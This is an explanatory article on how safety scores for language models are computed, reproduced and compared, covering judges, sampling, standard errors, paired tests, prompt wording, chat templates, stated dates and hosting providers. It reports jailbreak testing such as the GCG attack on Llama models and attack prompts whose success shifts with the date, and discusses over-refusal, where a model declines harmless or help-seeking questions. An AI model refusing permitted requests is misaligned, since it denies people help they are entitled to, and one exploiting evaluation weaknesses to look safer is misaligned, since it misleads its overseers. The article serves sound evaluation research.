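# Fair comparison and reproducibility in safety tests of language models

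## How a safety score is made, and what it means to reproduce one

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks online, and some ask for things that could hurt somebody. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests, then test whether the training worked. In the basic test described in an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the tester gives an AI an input and applies some grading logic to the output. The safety score is the average grade over many repetitions, for example a thousand.

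People mostly use these scores to judge whether one model is safer than another, or than last year's. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" ("evals" is short for evaluations).

Anthropic uses those evals to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide on a release. The evals also matter to companies and public bodies choosing a model. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) ties "confident adoption" of AI to shared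 ways of understanding the systems. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose earlier name referred to AI safety institutes. Regulators have had little information of their own to rely on. In September 2026 NPR reported that no law required developers to bring in outside evaluators, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers.

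The public mostly sees these scores in summary. Anthropic reports on its *Transparency Hub*, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more factual questions right than Claude Sonnet 5 but also gave slightly more wrong answers. The newer model comes out ahead when Anthropic weighs right answers against wrong ones, so the result depends on the chosen weighting. Developers usually publish a longer report, called a system card, with each release, but NPR found that these can give little detail about how the testers arrived at their results.

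### One request, from choice to score

Suppose a safety test contains the question "How can I read my partner's private messages without them finding out?" This is the *request*, the harmful or borderline thing that the test item is about. Someone decided that it belongs in the test and that a helpful answer counts as a failure. Test builders usually work from a list of hazard categories, and a different list would give a different test.

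The *target model*, the model whose behaviour the test measures, always receives the request together with other text. A developer or an operator (a phone company running a help desk, say) can put a *system prompt* in front of it, with standing instructions about the model's role and manners. The software then adds a *chat template*, which consists of formatting tokens that mark where the instructions stop, where the user's message begins and where the reply should start. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. Each family of models has its own template because each learned from conversations marked up differently. The date and descriptions of any tools may also be included. All of this together is the *rendered input*, and two testers who both say they asked about the partner's messages may have sent rather different rendered inputs. This is one reason Anthropic's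 *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* warns researchers against testing through the programming interface when their claim is about a consumer chatbot.

Next the model answers, and here chance comes in. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The software turns the raw scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and goes round again. A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

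$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are likely to open the reply: "Sorry", with a raw score of 2, and "Sure", with a raw score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model opens with "Sure" 27% of the time. At 0.5 that falls to 12%, and at 2 it rises to 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of "Sure" does too. The opening words influence much of what follows, so the same model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on another purely because of random sampling. For this reason, Anthropic's guidance for wellbeing tests recommends running each evaluation several times and averaging the results. Some tests instead count a request as a failure if the model complies on any of several attempts, which measures something different and gives a higher failure rate.

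A *judge* then grades the reply. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model following written instructions. Many replies are hard to grade. For example, one might open with a stern warning and then supply half a method. The choice of judge can affect the score more than anything else. For one family of attacks, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an average success rate of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a model as judge.

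Averaging comes last. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which the test counts the model as having complied. (Testers often use the name even when the "attack" is just a plain question.) If the target model complies with 40 requests out of 1,000, its attack success rate is 4%. That figure comes with a margin of error, since other requests of the same kind, or other draws of the replies, would have given a slightly different count. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* encourages researchers to report the standard error beside every score. For a simple share $p$ of $n$ independent requests, with one attempt at each, this is

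$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 0.62 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors either side, so it runs from 2.8% to 5.2%. With 4 failures out of 100 the score would still be 4%, but the interval would run from about 0.2% to 7.8%, which is nearly useless for telling two good models apart. Anthropic's rough guide for wellbeing tests is at least 1,000 distinct items where each is a single question and answer, and at least 100 where each is a complex conversation.

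The margin matters more once there are two models. Suppose a rival scores 5.5% on a test of the same size. The gap is 1.5 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 0.95 points, and the 95% interval for the gap stretches from about −0.4 to 3.4. The first model may well be safer by this measure. The test hasn't shown it. (If both models faced the same 1,000 requests, an analysis that compares them request by request can often narrow the interval.)

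A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing everything, which would give it a perfect 0% but make it useless. Refusing harmless requests is called *over-refusal*, and testers measure it with a second set of questions that look harmful but aren't, such as "How can I tell whether someone is reading my messages?" Over-refusal can itself cause harm. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm, where a model that declined every question would do well on a refusal count but fail to direct anyone to human help.

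In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a researcher who writes on AI and biology, recommends treating safety tests like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Statisticians call the true quantity that a number is meant to estimate the *estimand*, or more plainly, the *target quantity*. For the 4% in the example above, it might be the share of all requests about covert surveillance that this model would comply with on a first attempt, under this system prompt and at this temperature, as graded by this judge. Changing any part of that description changes the target quantity, even if the label on the chart stays the same.

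*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists what a tester must state before anyone can interpret a safety score: the behaviour that counts as harmful, what the attacker has access to, the number of attempts and when to stop, the judge and its rules, how much the system over-refuses, and the exact system under test (model version, system prompt, sampling settings and tools). Ulurmak and Kurban argue that if any of these is missing, two similar attack success rates may estimate different things.

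### Reproducing, replicating and comparing

Scientists across fields have used the words *reproducibility* and *replicability* inconsistently for years. The National Academies tried to settle their meanings in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The report defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and *replicability* as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question and each gather their own data.

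Reproducing a safety score means running the same requests with the same rendered inputs, settings, target model and judge, and getting the same figure. To replicate it, another team would write new requests about the same kind of harm and see whether the model complies about as often. Older computing papers may use the two terms the other way round, as the ACM, the main society of computer scientists, did until it swapped them in 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records the change.

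The National Academies expect near bit-for-bit agreement from many reproductions, and treat replication as a matter of degree. Random sampling makes such close agreement harder to achieve. A tester who runs a model on local machines can fix the *seed*, the number that starts off the random draws. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of attacks and defences that comes with its own testing software, this allows exact replay as long as the hardware and software versions also stay the same. Testers can't count on exact replay with a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The best they can usually hope for is a second score close to the first. The two scores should be quite close, because a rerun uses the same requests and only the replies vary by chance. The standard error above also accounts for chance in the choice of requests, which affects a replication because it uses new ones.

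AI research in general has a middling record on the easier of these two tasks. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen, 2026) cites an attempt to reproduce the 30 most-cited AI studies, which found a reproducibility rate of 50% with a limit of 40 working hours per study, and a separate estimate of 63.5% for machine learning. In the paper's own review of 918 papers from 2022 to 2024, 6.72% of the links to code were dead or led to an empty page. These figures cover AI papers of every kind, and safety tests have the added problem that developers often keep the model, and sometimes the prompts, private.

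Both definitions apply to a single model's score, so a claim that one model is safer than another also requires *comparability*, which means that a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the two models. Everything else that affects the score must be the same for both models, or differ only in ways that don't change the result. Suppose one company reports 2% for its model on its own test and another reports 5% on its own. Even if both figures could be reproduced exactly and independent teams replicated them, a buyer still wouldn't know which model is safer. Real comparisons often have this problem. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that covers the several sides of safety and that developers of the leading models apply consistently.

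A comparison can also be fair but impossible to repeat. Suppose a laboratory tests two hosted models in the same week with the same requests, settings, number of attempts and judge, and finds a gap of 10 points. If one provider withdraws its model three months later, the comparison is no less fair, but nobody can run it again. *SoK* treats results from hosted models as measurements tied to a date for this kind of reason, and its software logs the prompts, replies, judge's decisions and settings of every run. With such a log, another team can grade the stored replies again and recompute the averages. But it can't find out whether the withdrawn model would have given similar replies if sampled again, or how it would have responded to new requests.

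A test can also be perfectly reproducible and still favour some of the models it tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, contains an example. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safeguards. The benchmark used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to generate the prompts for one of its attacks, and it also tests a compressed copy of that model. Its documentation acknowledges that a model used to create the prompts could be at an unfair disadvantage, since the final attacks were selected partly because they worked on that model.

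Rerunning the benchmark would never expose the problem, because the fixed prompts put the same model at a disadvantage and produce the same score each time. In the extreme case, the builders keep only the prompts that succeeded against model A. Model A then fails nearly all of them by construction, while model B, which may be no safer, passes some only because the prompts weren't chosen for their success against it. A replication would have a better chance of exposing the problem, provided the new team wrote its prompts without help from either model.

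## Why different prompts make a ranking unfair

The argument against ranking models by their scores on different prompts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's score depends on the prompts in the test as well as on the model.
2. If two models face different prompts, the gap between their scores mixes a difference between the models with a difference between the prompts.
3. A ranking claims to be about the models alone.
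4. So a ranking that rests on different prompts is unsupported.

A ranking based on different prompts may happen to be correct, but the scores give no reason to think so. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw a parallel with medicine. If a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, that doesn't show that the new treatment is better. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same fault.

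### Do scores depend on the prompts?

Safety scores depend on the prompts used. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked models by how often they answered harmless questions, using two sets of prompts made by different procedures. GPT-4o fell from third on one set to ninth on the other, while Grok 4 rose from sixth to third. An audit, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), found that a model can look well calibrated on one over-refusal benchmark and refuse far too much on another.

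A model's rank and score don't always change with the prompts. In *SSP-Bench*, Claude-3.5 came last on both prompt sets, with nearly the same score (67.2% and 67.8%). But a tester can only learn that a model is this consistent by testing it on more than one set.

### How different prompts can reverse an order

Suppose testers sort harmful requests into direct ones, which ask for something harmful outright, and indirect ones, which only hint at it. Model A fails by complying with 2% of the direct requests and 30% of the indirect ones. Model B complies with 5% and 40%, so Model A is safer on both kinds.

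Now suppose that A's developer uses a test with 20% direct and 80% indirect requests, and B's developer uses the opposite mix. The scores are

$$S_A = 0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 24.4\%$$

$$S_B = 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 12\%$$

Anyone who sees only these totals will conclude that B is about twice as safe. Statisticians know the pattern as Simpson's paradox. On B's mix, A would have scored 7.6%, so one can split the 12.4-point gap into two parts:

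$$24.4 - 12 = (24.4 - 7.6) + (7.6 - 12) = 16.8 - 4.4$$

The harder prompts raised A's failure rate relative to B's by 16.8 points, and A's better behaviour lowered it by only 4.4. This split depends on which mix is used to compare the models' behaviour. On A's mix, B would have failed on 33% of prompts, which makes the two parts 21 and −8.6 points. If both models face the same mix, with a share $w$ of direct requests, B's failure rate exceeds A's by $3w + 10(1-w)$ points. A therefore has the lower failure rate on every shared mix, by between 3 and 10 points depending on the mix.

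Readers can correct for different mixes of requests if both developers publish a failure rate for each kind of request and mean the same thing by "indirect". They can then recalculate both overall failure rates using the same mix. They can't do this if the developers publish only the overall rates.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that an analyst can test the gap between two models even when they answered different random subsets of the questions. If both subsets are drawn at random from one pool, any difference in difficulty is due to chance, which the standard error already accounts for. If the prompts differ in kind, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. Two companies that each write their own test have no common pool. Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing figures across papers when a difference in protocol changed what was being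 measured.

### What a ranking claims to be about

A regulator might ask which of two chatbots gives more harmful replies to the people who actually use it. If one serves teenagers and the other serves programmers, the answer depends partly on what each group asks, and it might change if the two companies swapped customers. That question is legitimate, but it compares products together with their users. A table headed "safest models" should give a ranking that doesn't depend on who uses each model.

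Even a claim about the models alone needs a target quantity, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to state which distribution of harmful requests it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, draws a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in the first and not in the second, because estimates of the second have added uncertainty from the choice of test questions. A test may therefore give solid evidence that model A did better than model B on 200 prompts without giving solid evidence that A is safer with similar requests.

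A ranking can also be unfair when every model gets the same prompts, because the prompts themselves may be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues read through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found that some asked for harmless help, such as tips on using adult dating apps. They also looked at ten prompts that the earlier study had filed under forbidden political activities, and judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. Models that give harmless help get worse scores on a test built on such prompts.

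### What shared prompts gain

Testing models on the same prompts removes the difference in prompt mix and makes the comparison more precise. Wang (2025) explains the gain in precision with school exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both students sat the same exam.

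Suppose models A and B both face the same 200 harmful prompts. A fails 30 of them (15%) and B fails 20 (10%), and 18 of the failures are on the same prompts. The gap is 5 points. If the analyst treats the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1275 + 0.09}{200}} = 3.3 \text{ points}$$

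The 95% interval then runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, and the test hasn't shown a difference. But the analyst also knows how each model did on each prompt. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only A failed (12) and $c$ the number that only B failed (2). The paired standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.07 - 0.0025}{200}} = 1.8 \text{ points}$$

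The interval now runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 points, which excludes zero. The tester would need about 640 prompts for each model to get the same precision from separate samples.

Pairing helps because the two models fail on many of the same prompts. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is large when the models share many failures. If the failures had been unrelated, the models would have shared about 3 of them, and pairing would not have reduced the variance. Miller expects some overlap even between unrelated models and calls the reduction "free". The analyst needs the results for each prompt, though, because the published totals of 15% and 10% would be the same whatever the overlap.

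McNemar's test, a common test for paired results, uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If the models were equally safe, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each of those 14 prompts. A split of 12 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, would then occur about 1.3% of the time.

Paired comparisons often show that many models in a ranking can't be reliably told apart. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a capability test, put 13 models through the same 413 questions and ran McNemar's test on each of the 12 neighbouring pairs. Only two pairs differed significantly at the 5% level. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 42.9% to 40.0%, but it alone passed 52 questions and GPT-5.5 alone passed 39, a split that chance could easily produce. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates how many shared questions it would take to settle close calls. For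 two models that had split 241 disputed items almost exactly in half, the estimate was about 2.4 million. In a safety test where two models disagree on 7% of prompts, as A and B do above, a tester needs about 5,500 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference.

Few papers do any of this. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

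### The same wording can be harder for one model

As the MLCommons example showed, a shared test can still favour some models. This can happen even when nobody chose the prompts because they worked against a particular model. Suppose A fails 4% of requests under one wording and B fails 8%, but under another wording of the same requests A fails 9% and B fails 5%. Each comparison is clean because both models get the same prompts, but the two wordings rank the models differently. If the tester averages the results, both models have a failure rate of 6.5%.

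One can write a model's failure rate on a given wording as a sum:

$$\text{failure rate} = \text{average} + \text{model} + \text{wording} + (\text{model} \times \text{wording})$$

The wording term is how much harder the wording is for models in general, and it cancels when one subtracts two models' scores on the same prompts. The last term, how much harder the wording is for this model in particular, doesn't cancel. In the earlier example of direct and indirect requests, A was ahead on both kinds, so the last term changed only the size of its lead. Here it determines which model ranks higher. Pairing doesn't fix this, and neither does adding prompts in the first wording, which would only make the tester more confident in an order that the second wording reverses.

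People who design exams for humans have long worried about questions that are harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, a problem they call *differential item functioning*. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) applies the idea to language models, whose architectures may lead them to interpret the same question differently. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) states the general condition that comparing two populations' scores is valid only if the test items measure the same thing in both, a property called *measurement invariance*.

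The objection that different prompts make a ranking unfair is strongest when the models' scores are close. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked at hundreds of open models on five capability benchmarks and dropped the half of the questions whose difficulty depended most on a model's family (Llama or Qwen, for example). The overall order barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% after a random cut of the same size. On the fifth, the targeted cut made no more difference than a random one. No family gained consistently across all five.

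### How much wording matters in practice

Research on prompt wording began with capability tests. Papers from 2023 and 2024 found that trivial format changes caused large swings in accuracy. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case in which labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each written in five versions: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Every model received the same text and system prompt, at a temperature of 0. A judge model, which the researchers checked against a human on 185 replies, decided whether each answer contained usable harmful content.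 The table shows the percentage of requests that produced such content. The second-last column averages the five wordings, and the last counts a request if any of its wordings produced such content.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Average | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 16.8 |
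| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 25.1 |

The hypothetical reversal also occurs with real models. GPT-4o-mini looks about twice as safe as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original wording, but much less safe in Chinese. Both gaps are more than two standard errors, even if one treats the scores as separate samples. This is the most extreme reversal in the table, so luck may have exaggerated it. Five of the ten pairs of models keep the same order under every wording. GPT-4o has the lowest rate under every wording, though by only one request under the paraphrase.

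Some of the changes in ranking have more ordinary explanations. The judge rated only 82% of the indirect versions as keeping the original intent, compared with 94% of the Chinese ones, so DeepSeek-V3's fall from 18.9% to 6.8% may partly reflect milder requests. The reversal between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also depends on what the test counts. GPT-4o-mini refused more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both English and Chinese, so counting refusals would have kept the order the same. Gemini refused less often in Chinese than in English, but fewer of its Chinese replies contained anything usable. Zhou and colleagues also cut off every reply at 256 tokens, which may have hidden harmful detail that came later.

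Random sampling is a poor explanation for the changes in verdict between wordings. When Zhou and colleagues ran the original wording five times on two of the models, no verdict changed. Still, when they compared each rewording with the original on each model, only 6 of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In most of those six, the rewording made the model safer. They add that the tests had little power to detect modest effects.

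*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) also tested safety, using five paraphrases of each request that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. On average, models answered safely under all five paraphrases for 53% of the requests and unsafely under all five for 21%, while the verdict changed with the wording for the other 25%. Even this many changes need not make rankings unstable. If rewording changes the verdict about equally often for every model, it may raise or lower all the scores together.

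Capability tests offer better evidence on that point, because they cover more models and more rewordings. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, gave eight open models 1,500 problems in mathematics and general knowledge, each reworded about 20 ways. On average, the share of problems a model solved under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every wording. This gap is less alarming than it sounds, because adding rewordings can widen it but never narrow it, and a model could have such a gap while scoring the same total under every wording. The more relevant result for rankings is that largely the same kinds of rewording lowered scores across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would be perfect agreement). Much of the effect of wording is therefore common to all models, and giving them all the same wording cancels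 that part when their scores are compared.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found a similar result when they tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Most scores fell, but the ranking hardly changed. However, the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and a ranking is hard to change when scores are that far apart.

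In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested twelve open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable set-ups, and four of the models came first under at least one. One model's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89%. But two of the four winners came first under only one set-up each, by margins of one and three questions, and the method of reading off the answer distorted results more than the prompt format did. In earlier work, Hua and colleagues had similarly found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from bad marking. When they scored four open models on a science benchmark by the probability of each answer option, rankings under 12 prompt templates had an average correlation of only 0.30. When they used a judge model to mark the answers by meaning, the correlation rose to 0.92.

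That explanation doesn't explain away the safety results, because Zhou and colleagues already used a judge that scores responses by their meaning. Overall, the capability evidence suggests that rewording usually won't reverse a large lead on shared prompts but often will reverse a lead of about a point. There is less evidence on safety, but in the one study that gives scores for each wording, translation reversed even a 7-point lead.

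### Testing every model on many wordings

Evaluators can give every model the same requests in many wordings and report the spread of results. This keeps the benefit of shared prompts and shows where results depend on the wording. In the example of A and B, a reader would see 4% against 8% with one wording and 9% against 5% with another, and wouldn't mistake either result for the answer.

The tester still has to choose the wordings. A plain average gives each wording equal weight, but people don't use them equally often. In that example, A is safer if more than half of users write in the first style, and B is safer if fewer do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their five versions aren't a sample from any defined population, and three of their four rewordings came from the same translation software. The tester also has to check that every version still asks for the same thing.

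Testing with one wording can miss many of the problems that a larger set reveals. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, one wording revealed on average 53% of the requests that a model failed under any of five wordings, two revealed 73% and three revealed 85%. Thakur and colleagues needed more wordings for their mathematics and knowledge questions, where one rewording revealed 30% of the problems with unstable answers, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. These percentages are relative to the wordings that each team tried, so the same number of wordings would reveal a smaller share of the problems found with a larger collection.

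Five wordings of each of 370 requests make 1,850 prompts, but the results are not independent, because a model that fails one wording of a request is more likely to fail the others. An analyst who treats them as independent will report too small a margin of error. Miller found that on a reading test with groups of related questions, the correct standard error could be three times the one that assumes independence. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) covers both grouped questions and comparisons of more than two models. When the test uses the same wordings for every request, the simplest remedy is to average each model's results over the wordings of each request and then compare the models on the 370 paired averages.

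The choice of summary measure can affect a ranking as much as the choice of wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the third safest of the five models in the table by average failure rate, but the least safe by the share of requests it fails under at least one wording, because it fails on different requests under different wordings. The average suits a user who asks once in whatever words come to mind, while the second measure suits someone who keeps rephrasing until something works. A tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can also choose which model ranks safest.

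Over-refusal needs the same treatment, because it also depends on how a prompt is worded. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts. For between 6% and 18% of them, each model answered the original but refused at least one reworded version.

The average over five wordings ranks the five models in the same order as the original wording did, but some places in that order are more secure than others. GPT-4o ranked first under every wording, whereas GPT-4o-mini ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro under only two of the five.

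## What can differ when the prompt looks the same

Two tests that use the same request, word for word, can still differ in the rest of the rendered input and in how the model runs. The table lists eight such differences.

| Hidden part | How two tests can differ |
|---|---|
| Chat template | One uses the developer's official version, the other a version bundled with common software |
| System prompt | One sends the developer's recommended text, the other sends none |
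| Whitespace tokens | One includes an invisible space that the model expects, the other leaves it out |
| Stated date | The template fills in today's date, and the tests run on different days |
| Numerical precision | One stores the model's numbers with 16 bits each, the other with 8 to save memory |
| Hosting provider | Two companies run the same open model with different software |
| Output limit | One cuts replies off after 256 tokens, the other lets them finish |
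| Reasoning setting | One lets the model work through the problem at length before it answers, the other keeps this short |

The template, system prompt, whitespace and date are part of the rendered input. The other four can change the reply even when the rendered input is identical.

### One model in six set-ups

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how some of these details affect a safety score. They ran an automated attack called GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. They then varied the set-up in ways that a researcher might choose in good faith. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any prompt it tried along the way worked.

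| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's template, strict check on the attack's prompts, 16-bit numbers, system prompt | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| The attack tool's own, looser check | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed in the attack's prompts | 73% |
| 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With a system prompt, then, reasonable set-ups gave anything from 71% to 85%. Not all of that spread is real. If one treats the rows as separate samples of 100 requests, the gap between the reference and any other row with a system prompt has a standard error of about 6 points, and none of those gaps exceeds 8. The 14 points between the highest and lowest are about 2.4 standard errors, but picking the two extremes out of five exaggerates the difference. (The paper says that 8-bit numbers lowered the rate by 14%. That matches the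 gap to the 85% row, which also used a different template. Against the reference, the drop is 6 points.)

Removing the system prompt cut the rate from 77% to 47%, a drop of more than four standard errors, and made the model look safer. Someone who compared this 47% with a rival's 60%, measured with a system prompt, would probably put the two models in the wrong order.

Whitespace had an effect of similar size in a separate experiment on an older model, Llama-2-7B-chat. This model begins each reply with a token that stands for a space, and the attack software has to allow for it. The attack succeeded on 91% of 100 requests when the software did this and on 63% when it didn't, even though the model was equally safe in both runs. The difference is 28 percentage points, or a relative drop of 31%. Beyer and colleagues describe it as a reduction of 28%. A mistake in handling whitespace is also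 hard to spot, because many whitespace characters disappear when software turns tokens back into readable text.

Running every model through the same software may not avoid these problems, because the software may suit one model family and not another. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a testing toolbox from Beyer's group, replaces several of the chat templates in the Hugging Face library because they depart from the model developers' defaults. If a tester uses the library unchanged, only the models with a correct template get the format they learned in training.

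The number of requests that a computer handles at once can affect the replies. Testers usually process requests in batches to save time. Small numerical differences, or errors in how the software pads shorter requests to fit, can change which of two closely ranked tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then changes too. With the standard software, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply to a request in a batch as it gave to that request alone in only 19% of cases. *AdversariaLLM* raised that to 71% with its own code. These figures overstate the effect on a safety score, because a reply's wording can change without the reply becoming more or less harmful.

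### The date in the system prompt

Many chat templates automatically insert a line with the current date, so rerunning a test the next day with the same files produces a different rendered input. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, looked at eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards and found none that fixes the date by default. They also found 16 papers whose experiments used models with such templates. Thirteen of those papers named the type of processor, and none gave the date.

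Zahran and colleagues tested whether the date given in a system prompt affects safety results. They took 786 attack prompts, from six families of attacks, that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B, another small Meta model, when the system prompt gave the date as 26 April 2026. When they reran the prompts with the same date and set-up, all 786 produced exactly the same replies. They then changed only the date, trying eight others picked at random from 2024 to 2026. Between 67.9% and 84.9% of the prompts still succeeded, depending on the date. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 84% to 90% of 472 previously successful prompts still worked after a plausible change of date.

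The researchers retested only prompts that had already worked, so the number of successes could fall but not rise. The 15 to 32 point drop therefore doesn't show that the date changes the overall attack success rate by that much. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attack prompts succeed on Monday. On Tuesday, 160 of those succeed again, along with 40 that failed on Monday. The attack success rate is 20% on both days, but a tester who retested only Monday's successes would find that a fifth of them had stopped working, and might well attribute the change to a safety patch. The researchers don't report how many failed prompts would have succeeded on another date.

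Its capability tests suggest that such changes largely cancel out. Across six models from five developers and four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, changing one plausible date to another typically switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but the total score typically changed by only 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the batch size from 32 to 8.

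To test over-refusal, Zahran and colleagues gave the six models 100 harmless questions that look harmful. No plausible date changed any model's refusal rate by a statistically significant amount, either on these questions or on 100 unsafe ones. With so few questions, the test could have missed small effects, but it suggests that the attack results depend a good deal on how the researchers selected the prompts. Attacks that only just succeeded on one date can easily fail on another, while most ordinary questions aren't borderline.

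Two of the six models reason at length before they answer. For these models, changing from one plausible date to another altered the outcome for 10% to 14% of the 200 questions. Rerunning the test with the same date, but with the questions in different batches, altered the outcome for 8% to 9%, so not all of the changes can be attributed to the date. For one of the two models, gpt-oss-20B, most of the changes were in whether it reached a final answer at all.

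The date therefore matters most when reproducing individual replies or retesting a stored set of attacks. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a large gap between two models' overall scores. Differences in batch size and software version call for the same caution. In a pilot with 32 of the successful attacks, changing the batch size from one to four made 9 fail, and a software upgrade changed the verdict on 2.

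### The company that runs the model

Anyone can download an open model and host it, so the same model is available from many providers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, ranks the choice of provider as the largest source of variation in test results, especially for open models. Its figures come from capability tests, mainly GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a press report on the findings, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through the best of 15 providers and below 40% through the worst.

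Most of the causes Epoch AI lists for score differences between providers concern how providers serve the model, not its knowledge. Some providers rejected requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty or unfinished replies. A few set a lower limit on output length than they advertised. One never received the reasoning setting from the service that forwarded requests to it, so gpt-oss-120B scored the same there on low, medium and high. Outdated chat templates and differences in the underlying software can also affect scores. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked them wrong if they still failed, which it doesn't normally do for the scores it publishes. The gap between providers therefore reflects unreliable service as well as worse answers.

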